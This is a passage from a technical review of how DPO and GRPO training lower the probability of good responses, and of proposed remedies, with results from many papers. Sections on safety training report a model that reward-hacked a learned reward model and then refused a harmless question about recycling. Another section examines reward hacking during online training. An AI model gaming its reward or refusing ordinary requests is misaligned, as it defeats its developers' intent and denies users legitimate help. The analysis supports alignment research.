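The incorrect solutions to the worst-affected problems were often nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes smaller than 30. An incorrect solution listed the primes correctly, then dropped 29 from the final set and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of that solution, including the correct list, which also appears in the right solutions. Other penalized solutions had the right answer in the wrong format.

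The theory behind this extends the third theorem of Razin and colleagues from pairs to groups. It predicts that the likelihood of correct solutions rises less when their hidden embeddings resemble those of the incorrect ones. Deng and colleagues based a score on this prediction and compared it with the one-update measurements. Among 57 problems for DeepSeek-1.5B, the ten with the highest scores included five of the ten with the smallest gains, where chance would give fewer than two. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the overlap was six of ten.

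The results so far concern a fall or a shortfall in the probability of correct solutions. The penalty on incorrect solutions, which held back correct ones, did not make the model less accurate overall and may have made it more accurate. Full GRPO training on the MATH dataset raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 19.1% to 41.1%. Without the penalty, the average was 39.8%. The difference of 1.3 points is small, and half of it comes from a single problem on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition.

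### When the decline feeds on itself

Displacement did much more damage in models that search for information before they answer. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, each with 3 and 7 billion parameter versions, to answer questions by querying a copy of Wikipedia. With ordinary GRPO, the reward of all four models dropped to zero within 300 steps.

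The decline had three stages. At first, reward rose but the probability of correct responses stayed flat. In one run, that probability then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120, while reward kept rising. After about step 120, the probability fell sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training broke down. Late in training, the models produced random tokens.

The probability of individual responses can fall while reward rises, as long as the number of correct responses grows. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, always in the same words. If it later has ten correct responses with a probability of 5% each, its accuracy has risen to 50%, although each correct response is only a quarter as likely as the original one. The slow decline that preceded the failure was therefore not itself a failure.

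Deng and colleagues give two reasons why search makes displacement worse. First, a wrong answer often starts with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalizes that query along with the wrong answer. Second, search results are text the model did not write. The more rounds of search a response includes, the less probability the model assigns to its own next words, and unlikely responses produce larger updates when training lowers their probability.

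In online training, these effects can reinforce one another. A less confident model produces less likely responses, which become the next training data and cause larger updates. To check whether the effect was growing, Deng and colleagues applied single GRPO updates to checkpoints from different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, the probability of correct responses fell for more than half of the questions they tested. A stored dataset can also contain unlikely responses, but those responses stay the same as the model gets worse.

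Training remained stable with an added penalty on falling probabilities, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone that displacement caused the collapse. The KL penalty offered little protection because its weight was only 0.001, so one point of reward offset 1,000 nats of KL. The runs recorded probability, entropy, gradients and reward but not KL, so they do not show whether KL would have given an earlier warning.

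Earlier work that Deng and colleagues cite found PPO more stable on such tasks. PPO was not always more accurate, however. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, it averaged 43.1% over seven question-answering benchmarks, while the best GRPO checkpoint before the collapse averaged 35.0%. With each of the other three models, PPO scored about one point below the corresponding GRPO checkpoint.

### Squeezing and the loss of diversity

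In the search runs, entropy rose steeply before the collapse. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, arguing that GRPO concentrates probability on already dominant solutions, so the model explores fewer alternatives. It attributes this to the squeezing effect, in which lowering an unlikely token's probability mostly raises that of the most likely token.

They consider only the downward push. As with DPO, the upward push cancels the squeezing where the responses share a context. In this case, it does so because the advantages add up to zero. Squeezing can therefore arise only after the responses diverge.

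Sampling can produce the same outcome more simply. GRPO reinforces a correct solution only when the model samples it. If one correct solution has a probability of 0.40 and another has a probability of 0.04, the first appears about ten times as often and so receives about ten times as much reinforcement.

Huo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems. They gave each model 128 attempts at every problem in five competition sets of 30 problems each, and measured exploration by Pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once. The table shows the average over the five sets, given as a range across the three training set sizes.

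| Model | Solved at least once, before GRPO | After GRPO | Accuracy per attempt, before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 40.0% | 36.0% to 37.3% | 3.0% | 2.9% to 3.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 34.7% | 47.3% to 50.7% | 2.4% | 8.6% to 9.2% |

The smaller model solved fewer problems after GRPO, but its accuracy per attempt did not change. This is consistent with a loss of diversity, though the drop was only four to six problems out of 150. The larger model improved on both measures, on every set and with every amount of data. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's probability is more concentrated to begin with, and that squeezing concentrates it further.

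These results measure accuracy and the range of problems solved. They do not directly show where the probability went, so they are weaker evidence for squeezing than the next-token measurements Ren and Sutherland made during DPO. They also do not show whether the models that lost diversity had moved further in KL.

### A safety task on which offline training did better

Online training with a learned reward can also perform worse than offline training. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests while answering safe ones. The offline methods learned from a dataset of compliant responses and refusals. The online methods sampled four responses per prompt and scored them with a separate reward model.

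They also introduced f-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that trains the model to separate above-average from below-average responses. It measures the separation with an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes KL and chi-squared divergence. They tested six f-divergences with f-GRPO and applied the same six to the offline data. The combined score in the table averages a robustness score, based mainly on resistance to harmful requests, and a utility score from three general benchmarks.

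| Training | Combined score, 7B | Combined score, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO, six variants | 37.0 to 54.6 | 26.8 to 35.0 |
| Offline training with the same six divergences | 51.2 to 66.1 | 40.7 to 57.1 |

For each divergence and model size, offline training beat online training. But the results do not show that either approach is better in general, since f-GRPO beat DPO in seven of twelve cases. Even between GRPO and DPO, the better method depended on the test. With the 7-billion-parameter model, attacks that append an optimized string to a harmful request succeeded 62% of the time after GRPO and 37% after DPO. On SALAD, another set of harmful requests, the rates were 67% and 79%.

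Haldar and colleagues attribute the poor online results to reward hacking, in which training exploits the reward model until the language model refuses everything. In their example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint after GRPO training. One example does not show how often this happened, and other results for the same model are hard to reconcile with blanket refusal. Harmful requests succeeded 98% of the time in one test and 97% in the other, but both rates should have been close to zero if the model refused everything. The model scored 2.5% for following instructions, compared with 35.7% after DPO, so its output had clearly degenerated, perhaps into text that the safety tests did not count as a refusal.

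The paper's own theory gives another reason to doubt that reward hacking is the whole explanation. With unlimited samples, f-GRPO gives no probability to below-average responses and ends up producing only the highest-reward responses, while GRPO always leaves some probability on the others. If the trouble came from optimizing a flawed reward too hard, f-GRPO should have done worse than GRPO, but it did better in eleven of twelve cases. Real runs with four samples per prompt may behave differently from the theory.

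The source of supervision could explain much of the gap. The offline methods learned from examples made for this task, while the reward model had learned general preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. When Haldar and colleagues averaged the offline and online losses, the scores were close to those of offline training and far above those of online training alone. GRPO also worked well with a more reliable reward, from a program that checked answers. It raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from 21% to 72%. The safety runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the mathematics run, so the reward was not the only difference.

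All the safety runs used a KL weight of 0.1, but the comparison doesn't match the finished models on KL divergence. The online models may have moved much further from their starting points, or hardly at all.

### Cautious offline training before online training

Many developers start with DPO and then continue with online reinforcement learning. Sahoo and colleagues report that a high β in the DPO stage increases later reward hacking. This is unexpected, because a high β should keep the model close to its reference, where the reward model is more reliable.

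In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then trained online on GSM8K problems with three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each. The learned reward and the share of correct answers were each divided by their starting values. Hacking damage is the sum, over the run, of the amounts by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy. It was 31.1 at a β of 0.31, 43.0 at 1.00 and 145.8 at 2.38.

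This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six. The online KL penalty also grew with β, so the runs differed in both stages of training. The gap was negative most of the time, and the damage measure ignores negative gaps. At the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the first accuracy measurement in that run was zero. The formula adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would count as 3 million. Any correct answers would then make the gap hugely negative and keep the damage score low, whether or not the model exploited the reward.

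The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β reduces the DPO model's entropy, so it produces responses that the reward models judge inaccurately. But entropy was nearly the same at all three values of β, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the proof in their appendix implies that it should not fall as β rises. The high-β model's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. Only the disagreement among the reward models changed as their explanation requires, rising from 1.80 to 2.09.

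Sahoo and colleagues varied β but did not report the KL divergence each DPO model reached, which β alone does not determine. The three models had similar entropies, so they may have differed little when online training began. If so, the experiment mostly compared different online penalties and provides little evidence on whether a small KL after DPO protects against reward hacking later.

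## What the proposed remedies reveal about the causes

Researchers have tried to repair DPO by adding terms that support y+, by pushing y- down less, and by generating fresh responses during training. Each repair also tests a suspected cause. For example, if pushing y- down also lowers y+, pushing it down less should reduce that drop. But a repair can keep y+ probable without improving the model's answers, or improve its answers to ordinary requests without making it safer.

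DPO moves the parameters along g+ − g−, where g+ and g− are the directions that raise the log-probabilities of y+ and y- fastest. Several of the repaired losses move them along g+ − w g− instead, with a weight w below 1. For a small step on a single pair, y+ then loses probability only if

w (g+·g−) > ‖g+‖².

At w = 1, this is the gradient-entanglement condition. At w = 0.5, the likelihood of y+ can fall only if g− is more than twice as long as g+. At w = 0, the loss has no term that pushes down the likelihood of y−, so training is SFT on y+.

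### Terms that support the preferred response

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, in the paper *Smaug*. As Cho and colleagues write it, the loss for one pair is

−ln σ( r+ − r− − k × max(0, −r+) ),

where r+ and r− are the implicit rewards of y+ and y-, and k sets the strength of a penalty. The penalty is zero while y+ is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once y+ drops below that level, r+ counts 1 + k times, so w becomes 1/(1 + k).

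The penalty in DPO-Positive keeps y+ from losing probability. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while DPO-Positive raised that of y+ and lowered that of y-. In a toy task with four prompts and four responses per prompt, however, DPO-Positive still raised the probability of some responses that the data did not cover.

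DPO-Positive guards against displacement, but exploitation can occur without displacement. In the refusal example, suppose the probability of y+ stays at 0.30, that of y- falls from 0.30 to 0.01, and that of the harmful answer rises from 0.20 to 0.49. The penalty is zero because the probability of y+ has not fallen, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.538, exactly as under DPO.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added an SFT term that supports y+ throughout training:

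loss = DPO loss − α × ln π(y+ | x) / length of y+.

They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school-level problems from GSM8K, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They did much the same for competition problems from MATH and for science questions from ARC-Challenge. The table shows accuracy after one round of training, with α at 1.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
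| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, the log-probability of the correct solutions (y+) fell under DPO but rose when the loss included an SFT term on them. Fine-tuning on y+ before DPO, instead of during it, gave only 60.3% accuracy, so a better starting point did not replace continued training on y+. The combined loss also beat SFT alone, which raised the probability of the incorrect solutions (y-) almost as much as that of y+. Penalizing y- is therefore useful, at least when another term keeps the probability of y+ from falling.

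The probability of y+ was still a poor guide to accuracy. Under DPO, this probability fell on GSM8K while accuracy rose by 6.2 points, and it rose slightly on MATH while accuracy did not improve. On MATH, SFT alone achieved most of the gain from the combined loss.

The incorrect solutions all came from the model itself, so displacement does not require a y- from another source. Pang and colleagues are unsure whether the SFT term is necessary when the responses come from other models. Cho and colleagues tested one such case, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and stored reasoning data, and the term did not help, with GSM8K accuracy at 27.5% for DPO and 26.9% with the term added. In their 100-epoch run, the term drove the probability of y+ toward 1 and moved the model far from its reference.

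Cho and colleagues argue that the term dominates training at common settings, since with α = 1 and β = 0.1 its push on y+ is at least ten times that of DPO. However, their formula does not divide the term by the length of y+, so w starts at about 0.05, which is close to pure SFT. With that division, w starts at 0.91 for a 200-token response and falls to 0.5 once the growing margin has reduced the factor c from 0.5 to 0.05. The same α can therefore slightly correct DPO or almost replace it with SFT, depending on whether the term is divided by length.

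### Weakening the push against y-

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (*DPO-Shift*, 2025) changed the weight directly by multiplying the log-ratio of y- by a factor f, so that w = f. They proved that, compared with a DPO step, this changes the log-probability of y+ by an amount proportional to (1 − f)(g+·g−). In a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, g+·g− was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and for these pairs pushing y- down less leaves y+ with a higher log-probability. For most of the rest, pushing y- down raises the log-probability of y+, so a weaker push raises it less.

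The factor f also removes one of the flat directions in the DPO loss. If y+ and y- both lose L nats of log-probability, the DPO loss does not change, but under DPO-Shift the quantity inside σ changes by −β(1 − f)L. The DPO-Shift loss therefore rises when f is below 1. When f is above 1, the loss falls, and training can keep reducing it by making both responses less likely. At f = 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. This result tests the role of the push against y- more directly than most experiments do, because the only change was to make that push 5% stronger.

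Weakening the push by 5% (f = 0.95) left y+ much more likely than DPO did. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on the preferred test responses and found 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with f = 0.95. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. Yet answers were no better on MT-Bench, where a language model scores them from 1 to 10. Llama scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both.

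Of ten constant factors from 0.5 to 0.95, three beat DPO for Llama and none did for Qwen. With a factor of 0.5, both models scored clearly lower than with DPO, at 6.12 and 6.15. Yang and colleagues also report a higher win rate over DPO for factors near 1, but they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that keeps y+ probable.

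Bounded DPO (BDPO), which Cho and colleagues proposed, starts with a weaker push than DPO and weakens it further as y- becomes less likely. It replaces π(y−) in the loss with a mixture,

λπ(y−) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y−).

If z is the ratio of y-'s current probability to its reference probability, then w = λz/(λz + 1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, w starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when y- has lost 90% of its probability.

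The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y−), so the loss can't keep improving through y− alone. Cho and colleagues use this to prove that if the dataset has one pair and the loss never rises, y+ always keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability. In the refusal example with λ = 0.5, lowering y+ to 0.15 and y− to 0.01 gives a loss of 0.695, slightly above the starting value of 0.693, so the condition on the loss rules out this change. But the loss falls to 0.653 if y+ rises to 0.35 and the harmful answer rises to 0.44, so the harmful answer can still gain probability. The guarantee also does not extend to large datasets, where the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

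Cho and colleagues also tracked the combined log-probability of y+ and y- in their 100-epoch run. It declined steadily under DPO and stayed high under BDPO. For long responses, the combined value mainly indicates what happens to similar responses.

The effect on the model's answers was smaller. On IFEval, a set of 541 instruction-following prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.7 with DPO, 72.5 with DPO-Positive, 73.5 with the SFT term and 74.3 with BDPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.3, 26.5, 26.0 and 27.2, in the same order. BDPO scored highest on both models, but each score is from a single run, and chance could account for differences of one or two points.

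### Testing the squeezing explanation

Ren and Sutherland's account of squeezing predicts that pushing y- down does the most damage when y- is already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi designed Gate-DPO around this prediction. It multiplies the log-ratio of y- by a gate that weakens the push as y- becomes less likely. The gate depends on s, the geometric mean of the probabilities of y-'s tokens. With their settings, it is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05.

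An experiment compared the proposed remedy with other methods using Pythia-410M and Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows changes in the log-probability of responses, including unrelated ones to check for effects outside the preference pair.

| Training | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
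| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO and IPO are the most useful pair to compare because they reached the same margin. IPO has no gate and stops rewarding a larger margin at a fixed target, yet it removed most of the fall in the log-probability of y+. Compared with IPO, Gate-DPO kept the log-probability about 2 nats higher for y+ and 6 nats higher for unrelated responses. This is some evidence for squeezing, but most of the recovery in y+ did not require a rule that singles out unlikely responses. A small margin is not enough to prevent the fall, since extended SFT followed by DPO gave a similar margin and the largest fall in y+.

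The weak result for DPO-Shift contrasts with its large effect on Llama 3-8B. Displacement also varied greatly. Across four models and two datasets, the change in the log-probability of y+ under DPO ranged from −11.90 to +1.13. With the gate, the log-probability of y+ rose in all eight model-dataset combinations.

Language-model judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons. With only 30 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the lower figures are consistent with no improvement.

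### A different divergence

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the divergence from which DPO derives its loss. KL divergence averages t ln t over the reference model's responses, where t is the ratio π/π_ref for a response. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a defective objective that applies this penalty only to responses in the data. Since t ln t is smallest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, the restricted penalty is smallest when every response in the data is about 63% less probable than under the reference model.

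If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the models that optimize the defective objective give every response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. Preventing this requires a function whose minimum is at t = 1 or above, where t is the ratio of a response's probability under the model to its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues chose (ln t)²/2, which is not convex, and called the resulting method SquaredPO. They prove that this condition on the minimum is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

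SquaredPO also limits how far training pushes y- down. Suppose β is 0.01 and y+ stays at its reference probability. When y- has fallen to 1/500 of its reference probability, DPO still pushes it down with 97% of the initial strength. SquaredPO's push grows stronger at first but has practically vanished by that point.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model's summaries. The methods they tested included χPO, which is based on the chi-squared divergence.

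| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The win rates show that SquaredPO prevented a decline in quality, but they do not show much improvement, because a model that training had barely changed would also win about half the time.

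### A KL penalty on fresh samples

Online training adds to DPO both regularization on the responses the current model generates and feedback on their quality. Song and colleagues separated the two with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds only the regularization. Each update combines the DPO loss on stored preference pairs with a reverse-KL penalty estimated from newly generated responses. No person or reward model rates these responses.

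In three runs of Pythia 1.4B on Reddit summaries, HyPO lowered the average reverse KL from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. With the 2.8B model, KL fell from 69.0 to 49.0 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The larger model's result is more convincing because the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs, more than half of its gain.

HyPO's results suggest that the missing KL penalty is part of DPO's problem, but they don't show that fresh samples are the best way to limit KL. Raising β or stopping training earlier can also reduce KL, and Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's win rate falls once KL is high. HyPO may therefore have reached a better point on the same curve of win rate against KL. Its win rates also remained below PPO's, which is consistent with feedback on quality having a separate benefit.

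Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO and to 8.09 after HyPO.

These test results do not include the probability of y+, but the penalty should discourage some forms of displacement. In the refusal example, reverse KL is higher when y+ loses probability than when y+ gains the probability that y- loses.

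### Fresh responses with feedback

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how recently the model had written its training responses and whether the loss lowered the probability of any responses. In one artificial task, the shortest response was best, but the reference model rarely wrote short ones. Training on newer samples improved results, DPO did better than running SFT on the preferred responses, and online DPO did best. In another task, the best length was close to the average in the data, and all the methods performed about equally well.

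With real preference data, DPO again improved answers more than SFT on y+, according to a separate reward model. This result and those of Pang and colleagues are evidence against removing the push on y- altogether. Tang and colleagues found an exception on Chatbot Arena conversations, where training only on the better responses closed the gap between offline and online training.

Tajwar and colleagues also saw displacement in one setting but not in another. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both the preferred and the rejected responses lost probability. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. They point to the larger model and the more distinct responses as explanations, since UltraFeedback can pair an answer from GPT-4 with one from GPT-3.5. Both the model and the data changed, so the comparison cannot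 separate their effects.

A smaller simulation varied only the number of prompts. With few prompts, y+ gained probability. With many, it lost probability to responses outside the data, even though both responses in each pair were sampled from the reference model. Interference between examples can therefore contribute to displacement, although the single-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues show that displacement can also occur without it.

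In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how recent the responses must be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. In offline training, the starting model wrote all of them. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored answers to general requests. The table shows accuracy on Math500 and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

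| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | not tested |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, copy updated every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58% to 59% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58% to 59% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO's pairs also came from the model's own responses, but it fell well behind on both tests as those responses became out of date. For mathematics, however, responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones. This fits the finding of Tang and colleagues that lightly shuffling online data did little harm. Whether training used DPO or GRPO also mattered less than whether the responses were regularly renewed.

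More data is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of training on new responses from the improved model. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs from the starting model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.1% to 74.8%. A second round of training on new responses instead raised it to 78.0%, and two further rounds brought it to 81.6%.

A model's answers can improve overall while individual good responses lose probability. Correct solutions can lose probability under GRPO, even though it trains on fresh samples. Fresh responses with accurate feedback seem to help mainly by directing the lost probability to other good answers.

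### Evidence on unsafe output

Most tests of these remedies used mathematics, summaries or general instructions. Mouiche and Bahi leave the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work. The clearest safety result for an added SFT term still comes from Razin and colleagues, who found that the term prevented a drop in refusals but worked less well than filtering by CHES score. The clearest safety result for renewed responses comes from Xu and colleagues, whose iterated DPO reached 99.9% safe answers.

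A high probability of y+ also does not establish that a model is safe. DPO-Positive, the SFT term, DPO-Shift, BDPO, Gate-DPO and SquaredPO use only the probabilities of y+ and y-, so their losses do not depend on how the other responses divide the remaining probability. That remainder is nearly all of the total when y+ and y- are long. Raising the probability of y+ can still help if similar refusals also become more likely, but this depends on how the network generalizes and has to be checked by sampling answers to unsafe requests.

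HyPO samples new answers but doesn't score them, so it treats a newly common refusal the same as a newly common harmful answer. Online DPO and GRPO can distinguish the two if the reward model does. Sampling new answers offers much less protection when the reward model is unreliable, as it may have been in the safety experiments of Haldar and colleagues.

### What developers use

Of the proposed remedies, the SFT term has the clearest record of use by developers. Cho and colleagues list Nvidia's 2024 technical report on Nemotron-4 340B among the works that combined it with DPO, and Pipano and colleagues list the same report among those describing the fall in probability. Nemotron-4 340B is far larger than the models in most displacement studies. Cho and colleagues also cite Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 as an example of DPO's wide adoption.

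By 2026, TRL, an open-source library for training language models, offered a setting that combined the DPO and SFT losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives an example that weights the two equally. Its explanation is that DPO may teach a model to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning without teaching it to produce correct reasoning. It recommends the cycle that Pang and colleagues used, in which the improved model writes the next round of responses.

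Online training has become common for reasoning models, and Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the wide use of GRPO to its success with them. *Index SLM Technical Report* instead changed the source of its preference data, using refusals that the model had written itself.
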